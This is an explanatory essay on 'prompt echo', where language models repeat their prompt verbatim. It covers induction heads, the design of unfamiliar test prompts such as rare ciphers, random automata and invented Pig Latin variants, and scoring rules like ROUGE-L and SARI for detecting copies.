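# Do language models repeat a prompt word for word when it is unlike their training data, and what would that show?

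## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Prompt echo is a failure in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a prompt by repeating it, or a long stretch of it, word for word without being asked to. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) studied the failure directly in small chat models in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*. It also appears in tests of other abilities. When Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked over a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols, 501 of 9,797 replies contained no valid single number. These included prompt echoes, but also blank replies, stray code formatting and spurious reasoning, so fewer than 501 were echoes.

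People sometimes draw a large conclusion from replies like these. Give a model an instruction far from anything in its training, they argue, and it simply repeats the input, which shows that it does not understand. There are three claims in that sentence:

1. Language models echo some prompts.
2. They echo more as prompts move away from the training data.
3. Echoing shows a lack of understanding.

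A few well-documented copies are enough to establish that models echo some prompts. They would not establish the much stronger claim that a model "simply repeats" whatever is unfamiliar, which a copy rate of 5% on unfamiliar prompts would refute. Testing whether echoing rises with unfamiliarity requires comparing copy rates on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, because a model could echo quite often and do so just as often on ordinary requests. Unfamiliar prompts are usually called out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data in some respect that the tester has to state: the task, the wording, the text to work on, or the role of the speaker.

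A copy rate alone does not show whether a model understands. Much of the appeal of inferring a lack of understanding from copying comes from a view that Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, after a phrase that Bender and co-authors introduced in 2021. On this view, a model relies only on which symbols tend to occur near each other and on some surface syntax. Someone who holds it will naturally think that a model repeats a prompt because it has no familiar phrases to use. Zimmerman and colleagues reject the hypothesis. They also warn that plausible output does not reveal the process that produced it, and the same caution presumably applies to bad output.

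### From prompt to reply

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program running the model picks one word, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the longer text. Each later choice therefore depends on both the prompt and the text generated so far, which matters a good deal for copying.

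Language models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. English words mostly correspond to single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that takes 27 tokens. An invented word usually breaks into several pieces that each appeared many times in the training data, so a model has the pieces it needs to reproduce a word that never appeared there.

A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large body of it. It can answer questions to some extent, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. But it treats a prompt as the beginning of a document, and a document that opens with an instruction may continue in many ways, including by repeating the instruction. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on a set of instructions, each paired with a suitable response.

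A base model and its instruction-tuned relative can respond very differently to the same task. In *SylloBio-NLI*, Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) gave several models short logical arguments about genes and asked whether the conclusion followed, true or false. The base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 repeated the prompt text in 88% of cases when the prompt held only instructions, and in 69% when it also held worked examples. Its instruction-tuned relative, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, followed the instructions in 90% of cases without worked examples. Both models received the same arguments, so an unfamiliar subject alone cannot explain the copying. The comparison is imperfect because the version numbers differ and the tuned model received its prompts in a chat format. Wysocka and colleagues mention domains outside the training distribution when they discuss misaligned replies, but they suggest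 the cause is bias from instruction tuning, which the base model had not undergone.

Tuning does not remove a model's earlier tendency to continue patterns either. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses conversations in which the user's instruction asks for one behaviour, while a run of earlier assistant turns, written by the experimenters, demonstrates another. If instruction and pattern can conflict like this, a tuned model that echoes its prompt might be following the pattern instead of the instruction, which is a different failure from being unable to interpret the instruction.

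There remains the question of how the program picks a token from the probabilities. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Models*, define as always taking the most probable token. The alternative is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a number called the temperature. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

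*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probabilities of "all", "the", "your" and "that" become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, if those are the only candidates. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0". McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) found in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that higher temperatures made generated text more novel but lowered its quality.

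A report that a model repeated its prompt needs to state the decoding setting. At temperature 1, replies are sampled at random, so a copy may be a rare result from a model that usually replies sensibly. Under greedy decoding, each token of the copy was the one the model ranked most probable at that point.

### How an induction head continues a copy

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built largely from attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head gives weight to certain earlier positions and carries information forward from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer.

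Suppose the text so far is A B C D ... A, where each letter stands for a token, and the model has to produce the next one.

1. The partner head has already stored, at each position, a record of the token just before it. The position of B holds the record "A came before", and the position of C holds "B came before".
2. The current token is A. The induction head compares it with the stored records and finds the match at B.
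3. The head gives its weight to that position and raises the score of B as the next token.
4. If the program picks B, then B is the current token, the match is now at C, and the head raises the score of C.

In the notation of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the circuit matches the current token, *x*ⱼ, to an identical earlier token, *x*ᵢ, and raises the score of the token that followed it, *x*ᵢ₊₁. The copied token then becomes the current token, and the same step can copy the next one. In an example from Olsson and colleagues, induction heads favour "sat on the mat" after the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A common word such as "the" may have appeared several times with different words after it, but the circuit can also match the tokens just before the current one, so a copy should become less ambiguous as it gets longer.

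The procedure works the same way whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues stress that the head applies a rule and does not store a table of frequent phrases, and they define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of completely random tokens. A model can therefore continue any text in the prompt verbatim, even an instruction that nobody has written before. Echoing might increase on strange prompts because the copying rule works equally well on them, while the model's learned expectations about what a good answer looks like probably influence its output less. This is a guess from the mechanism, and only measured rates can confirm it.

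An induction head also cannot start a copy by itself, because a new reply contains no token that could match the start of the prompt. Something else has to produce the first token or two before the head can continue the copy. Okulska and colleagues report that forcing the first few tokens of the prompt into the reply makes copies considerably more common.

Induction heads are a useful part of a transformer, not a defect. Olsson and colleagues propose that they account for most of a transformer's ability to use earlier text. Their evidence is strong and causal in small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational in large ones. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that disabling 1% of these heads substantially weakened learning from examples in the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*,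 Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report a second kind of copying head, which handles whole words and their meanings.

An echo is therefore odd evidence for the parrot view. An attention head that copies a new string is using the prompt, since the statistics of the training text do not contain that string, and it can copy the string even if it is meaningless. So a model can repeat a prompt without reciting its training text or interpreting the prompt, and the repetition does not show whether the same model could have carried out the instruction.

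### Repetition of other kinds

Models can also loop, repeating a sentence from their own reply, sometimes until they reach the length limit. Comparing the repeated text with the prompt is normally enough to tell a loop from an echo of the prompt. Research on the two has partly separate roots. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) contrasts work on attention heads that match patterns with work on individual neurons involved in repetitive generation. A model may also echo a prompt once and then loop on the copy.

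A model reproduces training data from memory. McCoy and colleagues found passages of over 1,000 words in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that also appeared in its training set. They suspect that such passages tend to be repeated in the training set. One 100-word passage that three of their other models all generated occurred 56 times in a training set that held 159 formulaic articles about different years of the same boat race. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* reports overlap in up to 15% of the text that popular chat models generate for ordinary requests, such as writing a letter. An echo doesn't require memory of training data, because its source is in the prompt. The two are easy to confuse when the prompt resembles training text or when a single score counts both. McCoy and colleagues, for example, counted a phrase as duplicated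 if it appeared in the training set or in the preceding context, though they checked that leaving out the context changed little.

Copying is correct when the user requests it, for example by asking for a paragraph back unchanged. The request can also be implicit. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* distinguishes extractive tasks, whose answer is in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, whose answer is not. After "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the model can copy the right continuation, "pen", from the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", it has to produce "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. A tester who wants to count echoes should therefore choose tasks for which returning the prompt is plainly wrong.

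"Prompt repetition" also refers to a technique for improving answers, in which the user submits the same prompt twice in a row. In this type of transformer, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so answer options placed before the question are processed without it. In a second copy, every token can draw on the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and found significant gains in 47 of 70 comparisons and no significant losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question, up to five times, and found no significant gain. In both studies the repetition is in the input, and the model need not repeat the prompt in its reply.

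Leviathan and colleagues observe that models trained to reason before answering often learn to restate parts of the request first. This complicates the definition of an echo. Nobody asked for the restatement, but it leads to an answer, so it would be wrong to count it as the same failure as a reply that contains only the prompt.

Some apparent echoes come from software that returns the prompt along with the model's answer. On the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the user alexszen reported in *Generate() returns full prompt plus answer* that this happened with Mistral models and phi-2, while flan-t5 returned only the answer. This is probably because Mistral and phi-2 extend a single sequence that starts with the prompt, whereas flan-t5 produces its output as a separate sequence. The fix is to remove as many tokens from the start of the output as the prompt contains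 before examining the reply. Wysocka and colleagues probably did something similar, because they recorded every reply from one model as empty, and a reply with the prompt still attached would not look empty.

### An early report from a user

In an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Verbatim prompt completion in instruct series*, a user of davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-following model, wrote that the completion was often "a word-for-word copy of the prompt". The user ran the same input twice with "Notes to summary", one of the ready-made configurations supplied with the model. One run returned the prompt and the other worked as expected. Another user advised using more descriptive language to tell the model to summarise and how to do it.

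The thread shows that people met prompt echo in ordinary use, but it is only an anecdote, with no count of copies and no comparison between kinds of prompt. It also fits poorly with the idea that models echo prompts unlike their training data. Summarising notes is not an unusual request, and the same input produced both a copy and a proper summary, so the model was evidently able to do the task. The advice to write a clearer instruction suggests that vagueness was the cause, but nobody in the thread reports testing this. The user had also hoped to make the model "more deterministic". Greedy decoding would have come close to that, but the reply it consistently produced might have been the copy.

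## Choosing prompts that are unlike the training data

Strictly, a prompt is out-of-distribution when it has almost no probability under the distribution that produced the training data. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, but adds that for complex real-world data sets it is not obvious how to say what falls outside the distribution. Developers of commercial chatbots usually keep their training data secret, and there is too much of it for people to guess its contents reliably. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (Bau and Andreas, 2021) gives three sentence openings that people had published even though they ought to be very improbable in English, among them "Let him easter" and "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". "Let him easter" comes from the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins, and another of the three was a typo on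 the New York Times homepage.

It doesn't help to define an unfamiliar prompt as one that never occurred word for word. A request for an email to a landlord about a leaking boiler, with names and dates, is probably a new string, but nobody would call it strange. A useful test makes the prompt unfamiliar in one stated respect and keeps everything else ordinary. The main candidates are:

- **The task.** Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order is much rarer than sorting them into alphabetical order.
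- **The input.** The task is common, but the text to work on is improbable, such as a sentence with its words scrambled.
- **The correct output.** Reversing a list of words is one task, but the answer may be an ordinary sentence or gibberish.
- **The vocabulary.** The prompt contains words that the model has never met, as in a nonsense-word text or an invented language.
- **A broken rule.** The prompt violates a regularity that held throughout the training data.
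- **The speaker's role.** The user writes as if they were the assistant.

A prompt can be unusual in one of these respects but not the others, and its effect on a model can differ a lot depending on which one.

### Rare tasks and improbable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, varied the probability of the task, the input and the output separately, using five models and 11 simple tasks. Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which Internet forums use to hide spoilers, is known as rot-13 and turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". A shift of 12 is no more complicated but over 100 times rarer in Internet text.

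Decoding is deterministic, so the probability of the answer should be irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter anyway, by way of Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the ciphertext. The second is the general probability of the answer as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. A language model's estimates of fit are imprecise, so several candidates keep some probability and the second factor helps to choose between them. If the task is rare, these estimates are even worse, and the model's output should shift towards text that is probable in general.

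GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary news sentence and 13% when it was improbable. The improbable sentences had some words replaced by unlikely ones and the rest shuffled, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Improbable answers also lowered accuracy on list reversal, from 97% to 53%. Improbable inputs lowered accuracy less. Accuracy at encoding into rot-13 fell from 21% to 11%, and on most of the tasks the probability of the input had little or no effect.

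McCoy and colleagues measured how common each task was by counting mentions of all 25 shift ciphers in C4, a public collection of web text. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most frequent. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used those shifts and under 3% of the messages that used any other shift.

On the rare shifts, the models' wrong answers were often well-known sayings or quotations rather than repetitions of the input. In one case the correct answer was a sentence about a doctor of humanities who had founded a university, and GPT-4 returned "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian account, because ciphertext is extremely improbable as English, so a bias towards probable text should push a model away from echoing it. The same bias might favour an echo when the input is an ordinary sentence.

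These results are dated, since they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 with simple prompts, and the claim was only that some tasks are harder than others, not that models could not do them. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which generates instructions for a model automatically, brought larger gains on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around from Z to A. A follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable, but the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The gap returned on harder material, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used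 far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version.

By 2026, leading models could almost certainly solve a shift cipher easily. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that an engineer used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five models the source code of 49 modern cryptographic schemes with known practical attacks. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes. Two models also found a previously unreported attack that recovers the secret key of another scheme, SpoC.

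Some ciphers remained difficult. In a test in *Rashid* (2026), a model had to undo an unknown letter substitution without being told the language of the original text. When the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. Tomokiyo expects a few historical ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI solve them. A task that was far beyond one model in 2023 may be routine for another in 2026, so a tester has to decide how unlike the training data a prompt should be for the particular model being tested.

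### Randomly sampled languages

A tester who invents a strange task by hand may unknowingly reinvent a familiar one. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) avoids this by drawing the task at random. Each task uses a language, which here means a set of strings made from the letters a, b and c. A finite automaton, a very simple machine with three states, determines which strings belong to the language. It moves from one state to another as it reads each letter, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Gupta and colleagues chose the moves and the accepting states at random.

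They set two kinds of problem. In the completion task, the prompt contains 30 strings from the language, each ten letters long, and the model has to extend a new five-letter opening into a string that the automaton accepts. In the labelling task, a 0 or 1 after each letter shows whether the string so far belongs to the language, and the model has to supply the last label. If the language consists of strings with an even number of a's, the prompt might be

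a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

and the answer is 1.

The baseline was an n-gram predictor, which uses only the last few symbols to predict the next one. A 5-gram predictor takes the final four symbols, here "1a0a", finds them earlier in the prompt, and predicts the symbol that followed them, which is 1, the correct answer. If there is no match, it tries the last three symbols, then the last two. An induction head follows a similar rule, so the baseline was a slightly more elaborate version of something transformers are known to do.

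| Predictor | Completion, % correct | Labelling, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random string / best constant label | 53.3 | 68.9 |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Best language model, structure not explained | 82.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| GPT-5, structure not explained | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, structure explained | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| Search through every three-state automaton | 100.0 | 96.4 |

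No language model beat the 4-gram predictor on either task unless the prompt explained the structure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned individual languages rather than a general theory of language.

The results with GPT-5 suggest that conclusion is too strong. Once the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the labels, GPT-5 did as well as exhaustive search. On the completion task, GPT-5 scored 66.0% when the prompt described the automaton in technical terms and 87.5% when it described a house whose rooms had red or green walls. Both prompts set the same problem, so the difference came from how GPT-5 used the description. GPT-5 was tested on only 30 languages, so each figure has a margin of error of several percentage points.

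Random sampling removes the bias towards well-known languages, but it cannot guarantee that every language is new, because there are only 78,786 three-state automata of this kind. It also doesn't separate novelty from difficulty. One automaton adds up its input letters as numbers and checks whether the total is divisible by three, a better-known problem than most. The two language models that Gupta and colleagues examined closely did worse on it than on the average automaton, as did the 6-gram predictor.

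The scoring also makes the study nearly useless for measuring how often models repeat the prompt. Gupta and colleagues ignored replies from which they could not extract an answer, so a model with 25 correct replies, one wrong reply and four with no extractable answer scored 25 out of 26. A reply that only repeated the prompt could easily have been one of the four they ignored. Anyone reusing such a benchmark to study echoing would need the raw replies.

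### Prompts that break a rule

The surest way to know that a prompt is outside the training data is to create the data and train a model on it. Mészáros and colleagues did this with six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In the language *aⁿbⁿ*, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the second rule, and no continuation can fix that. The model can still satisfy the first rule by adding one "a", which makes three of each letter. Mészáros and colleagues call following the remaining rule in this way "rule extrapolation".

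A transformer trained on *aⁿbⁿ* balanced the letters in all of the familiar prompts and 66% of the rule-breaking ones. An LSTM, an older kind of network, balanced 38% of the rule-breaking prompts, and choosing symbols at random would have balanced 15%. With a third letter added, the transformer balanced 19%, compared with 0.3% by chance. The networks' scores are averages of the best accuracy in each training run, so they are all somewhat high.

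On a language whose strings start with "b" and contain an even number of a's, the transformer followed the even-number rule in only 45% of rule-breaking prompts, which is below chance. It followed the rule in only 39% of familiar prompts, so it had evidently not learned it. Without the familiar prompts, the 45% result could easily be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

Bau and Andreas built their unfamiliar prompts in a similar way. They trained networks on strings from random automata, then took a valid string and added a symbol that could not follow it. The networks' next predictions were still orderly. A weighted product of two distributions described them well:

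*p*(next) ∝ *p*(next | earlier context)^λ₁ × *p*(next | last symbol)^λ₂,

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the influence of each part. In some cases this formula predicted a network's behaviour nearly as well as a second network trained on the same data. A prompt with zero probability in training can therefore still produce systematic behaviour, which neither ignores the prompt nor simply repeats it.

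It is also hard to decide what a model should do with such a prompt. The probability of a next token is the probability of the prompt followed by that token, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. If both are zero under the training distribution, the fraction is undefined, so the distribution does not determine a correct continuation. Mészáros and colleagues propose that an ideal predictor would weigh all the explanations consistent with the training data and favour the simplest. That standard is reasonable, but others are possible. With a base model, testers can't easily call an echo an error until they have said what the right continuation would be. An instruction usually settles this, which is one reason to test with instructions that have a checkable answer.

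These experiments give complete control over the training data, but they use small networks and toy languages. Someone testing a large chat model can use natural language but doesn't control what the model was trained on.

### Checking that a prompt is as unfamiliar as it seems

When a model's training data is closed, public collections of training text can partly substitute for it. McCoy and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public data set, for descriptions of Pig Latin, the children's code that turns "frog" into "ogfray". Versions of the code differ in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. The search found 68 cases of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay", 8 of "-hay" and none of "-say". When models translated into Pig Latin, their accuracy broadly followed these counts, although the five versions treat most words identically.

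Finding no matches for a prompt in a text collection does not prove that the prompt was absent from the model's training data. The model may have trained on other text, and a search for a phrase will miss a paraphrase or a translation. It is safer to name the collection and report the count as an estimate of how rare the prompt is there than to call the prompt unseen.

Testers can also use material written after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. This protects against memorised text, provided the model cannot search the web, but the task may still be familiar, since a new news report has much the same form as older ones. Unsolved ciphers have a similar advantage, because nobody had published the solution for the model to learn.

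Published tests also lose their novelty. McCoy and colleagues invented a variant of Pig Latin called Boar Etruscan, which adds "-uv" instead of "-ay", and posted their materials online. The training data of later models may well include it, so a new test needs a different ending.

Transcripts of a model's work, where they exist, can help to tell recall from new reasoning. Fluri and colleagues audited the successful attacks on schemes already known to be broken, and distinguished models that recalled a published attack from models that found a weakness in the source code. There is usually less to examine when a model echoes its prompt, but a model that names the source of a supposedly new puzzle shows that it had already seen the puzzle.

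Every unfamiliar prompt needs a familiar counterpart that is otherwise as similar as possible. Rot-12 and rot-13 make a good pair because they use the same procedure. *Rashid* compares languages disguised by a cipher with the originals, which keeps the content constant. Unfamiliar text often takes more tokens, so comparisons should also account for length. McCoy and colleagues controlled for input and output length in their statistical tests.

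Finally, a test with only two levels, familiar and unfamiliar, can miss how copying changes as prompts become less like the training data. GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply outside the three common shifts instead of declining gradually as shifts became rarer. Testing several degrees of distance would reveal such a drop and make it less likely that every prompt is too easy or too hard. When McCoy and colleagues tried two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, accuracy was 0% on most tasks, so any effect of probability could not be seen there. Copy rates would also hide any effect if a model copied every prompt or none.

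### One request in four versions

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chat model repeats its prompt more as the request becomes stranger. The tester asks the model to move the consonants at the start of each word in a sentence to the end of that word, then add two given letters. Every word has to change, so a reply that only repeats the sentence or the instruction is wrong. The tester spells out the rule in all four versions of the request, so the instruction's length and wording barely change.

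| Version | Letters to add | Sentence | Correct answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ay | The children played near the river. | Ethay ildrenchay ayedplay earnay ethay iverray. | Nothing: this is ordinary Pig Latin |
| 2 | ek | The children played near the river. | Ethek ildrenchek ayedplek earnek ethek iverrek. | The task becomes rare |
| 3 | ek | The near played the children river. | Ethek earnek ayedplek ethek ildrenchek iverrek. | The word order becomes improbable |
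| 4 | ek | The near plomed the chundrel rovet. | Ethek earnek omedplek ethek undrelchek ovetrek. | Three words become invented |

Each version keeps the earlier changes and adds one more. If the copy rate jumps between versions 2 and 3, scrambled word order is the likely cause, at least when the task is already rare. The tester would need another version, with "ay" and the scrambled sentence, to find out whether scrambling matters in ordinary Pig Latin. A real test would also use many sentences for each version. McCoy and colleagues used 100 for most of theirs.

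The steps in the table can change more than one thing at once. Scrambling the sentence makes both the input and the correct output less probable, so a change in copying could come from either. The invented words have the same number of letters as the words they replace, but they probably break into more tokens, which may make the letters easier or harder to rearrange. The tester can choose invented words whose token counts are close to those of the originals. The tester can also search a public corpus for "ek" used in this way, since children have invented many secret languages and one of them may already use it.

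## Deciding what counts as a copy, and counting it

Suppose the tester has collected several hundred replies to the Pig Latin requests. Some repeat the whole request, some return only the sentence, and others begin with "Sure" or break off halfway. The copy rate depends on which of these the tester counts as copies, so it is best to fix the rule before reading any replies.

The tester also has to choose what to compare the replies with. A prompt usually consists of an instruction and some text to work on, and a model may return only the text. If the instruction is 45 tokens long and the text is 9, that reply repeats only a sixth of the prompt, so a rule that requires most of the prompt to be repeated won't count it as a copy. It is safer to compare each reply separately with the instruction, the text and the whole prompt.

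### Four scoring rules

Exact match counts a reply as a copy only if it is identical to the prompt. It produces almost no false alarms, but it misses a copy that lacks only a full stop, unless the tester first removes differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation.

A rule based on the opening stretch compares the reply with the prompt from their first tokens and counts how many match before the first difference. Okulska and colleagues use this rule with a threshold of 40% of the prompt, partly to leave out ordinary answers that quote the prompt later in the reply. The rule misses any copy that follows an introductory word, and it counts as a copy any reply that restates the whole prompt and then answers it properly. Okulska and colleagues also stopped replies at 160 tokens but allowed prompts of up to 192 tokens in one of their sets, so a model could not have repeated the longest prompts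 in full.

The longest shared stretch is the longest run of consecutive tokens that appears in both texts, wherever it begins. This measure detects a copy that follows an introduction, but it also picks up legitimate quotations.

Word overlap is looser still. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual version of the score is

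ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*),

often multiplied by 100. Researchers normally compare a reply with a correct answer, but they can compare it with the prompt instead to look for copying. *Understanding Metrics for Paraphrasing* (2022) does this for paraphrases by two sizes of GPT-2, and finds more overlap with the source under greedy decoding than under random sampling. Overlap catches copies in which the model changed a few words. Its weakness is that a good answer may also share many words with the prompt, especially if the task is to edit a text.

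For example, a 50-token prompt might give two sentences from a lease and ask which one sets the date for paying rent. One reply copies the first 18 tokens of the prompt and stops. Another says "Sure", which is one token, and then copies all 50. A third answers correctly in 40 tokens, 22 of which quote the relevant sentence. For simplicity, we assume that the rest of the correct answer shares no tokens with the prompt, and we calculate ROUGE-L on tokens.

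| Rule | Copies 18 tokens and stops | "Sure", then the whole prompt | Correct reply with a quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Not a copy | Not a copy | Not a copy |
| Opening stretch, at least 40% of the prompt | Not a copy (36%) | Not a copy (0%) | Not a copy (0%) |
| Longest shared stretch, at least 40% of the prompt | Not a copy (36%) | Copy (100%) | Copy (44%) |
| ROUGE-L against the prompt, at least 50 | Copy (53) | Copy (99) | Not a copy (49) |

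Exact match and the opening stretch give a copy rate of zero, although two of the three replies do nothing but copy. The longest shared stretch counts the correct answer as a copy and misses the short copy. Overlap classifies all three correctly, but only because the threshold falls between 49 and 53. If the quotation were two tokens longer and the explanation the same length, the correct answer would score 52 and count as a copy.

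Measuring how much of the reply is copied also helps. Using the longest shared stretch, this share is 100% for the short copy, 98% for the reply that begins with "Sure" and 55% for the correct answer. A reply that restates all 50 tokens of the prompt and then adds a 200-token answer contains 100% of the prompt, but only 20% of the reply is copied. Publishing both percentages for each reply would let readers apply their own thresholds, and a person can read the borderline cases.

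The rule must also state whether it covers the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three open reasoning models began 71–86% of their reasoning traces on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by restating the question. These restatements are often paraphrases, such as "The problem is asking for the radius of a cylindrical can", so Hao and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect them by meaning, which was right about 91% of the time on held-out examples. Exact match would miss most of these restatements, but a semantic rule could label most of a working model's outputs as echoing. When Hao and colleagues inserted a restatement into reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, accuracy on those problems rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points in two reasoning models. A tester interested in failures should therefore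 score the final answer separately.

### Quality scores can reward copying

Ordinary quality scores can't replace copy detection, because a model that only copies its input can still earn some credit. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured how much in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, a large benchmark of written instructions. On 119 English tasks, a program that returned the input unchanged scored 14.2 ROUGE-L against the correct answers. GPT-3, a base model, scored 45.0 when the prompt contained a definition of the task and two worked examples.

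But in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) reported a ROUGE-L score of only 6.8 for plain GPT-3 on the same 119 tasks, less than half the score for returning the input. They gave it the definition without examples, used temperature 0 and set no marker for ending the output. GPT-3 usually produced "irrelevant and repetitive text" and kept going after it should have stopped. ROUGE-L penalises extra text heavily. If the correct answer is "Yes" and a model writes "Yes" followed by 99 other words, the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 100), or about 2 out of 100. So the 6.8 does not show that GPT-3 copied its prompts, and a model that did copy them might have scored higher.

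Wang, Mishra and colleagues also tried returning the answer to one of the worked examples, chosen at random. This scored 28.5 on English tasks and 50.3 on tasks in other languages, where GPT-3 scored 51.3. Many of the tasks have only a few possible answers, so an answer taken from an example is often correct by chance. When a prompt contains examples, researchers should also check whether the output copies them.

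Copying does even better on paraphrasing. Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, returned each input sentence unchanged and scored it with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in the output also appear in the reference answers. On a set of paraphrases from Twitter, the copies scored 65.26, against 45.74 for the best published model at the time. The copies still beat that model after Mao and Lee cut 42% of the words from the start of each sentence. On captions that different people had written for the same image, copying scored only 19.0, against 44.0 for the best model, because such captions often have little wording in common. A copy's score depends on how closely the reference answers resemble the input, not on the model.

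In text simplification, *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018) reports a BLEU score of 94.63 for unchanged sentences and 73.03 for sentences that people had split into simpler ones. The SARI metric handles copying better because it compares the output with the input as well as the references. It averages scores for the words a system adds, keeps and deletes. In *Simple and Effective Text Simplification Using Semantic and Neural Methods* (2018), unchanged text scores 0 for adding, 76.31 for keeping and 0 for deleting, which gives it a SARI of 25.44, the lowest of any system in the paper. The paper also reports the percentage of sentences each system left unchanged, which is a much more direct measure of copying.

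Even with SARI, an average score can't show that a model is copying. In *CoEdIT* (2023), a study of text editing, returning the input unchanged scores 27.6 overall, while the base models GPT-3 and LLaMA score 27.4 and 28.2. GPT-3's average is slightly closer to the copying score, but its SARI scores on the six individual tests differ from those of a pure copy by roughly 5 to 19 points. LLaMA's differ by no more than 1.2 points on any test, which suggests a lot of copying. On grammar correction, though, LLaMA scored 3.3 on a second metric where a pure copy gets 40.5. Perhaps it often copied the sentence and then kept writing, which would explain both results. *CoEdIT* reports that both models often repeated the input on harder tasks and attributes this to difficulty understanding the task, but the scores alone can't support that explanation.

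### When returning the text is correct

Grammar correction is a poor task for counting copies, because many sentences need no correction. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) reports that correctors changed only 38% of the sentences in NUCLE, a collection of student essays. A program that returned every sentence unchanged would therefore match the correctors' versions exactly 62% of the time. When a sentence does need correcting, the right answer may differ from it by only a few characters, so a rule based on overlap would count good corrections as copies.

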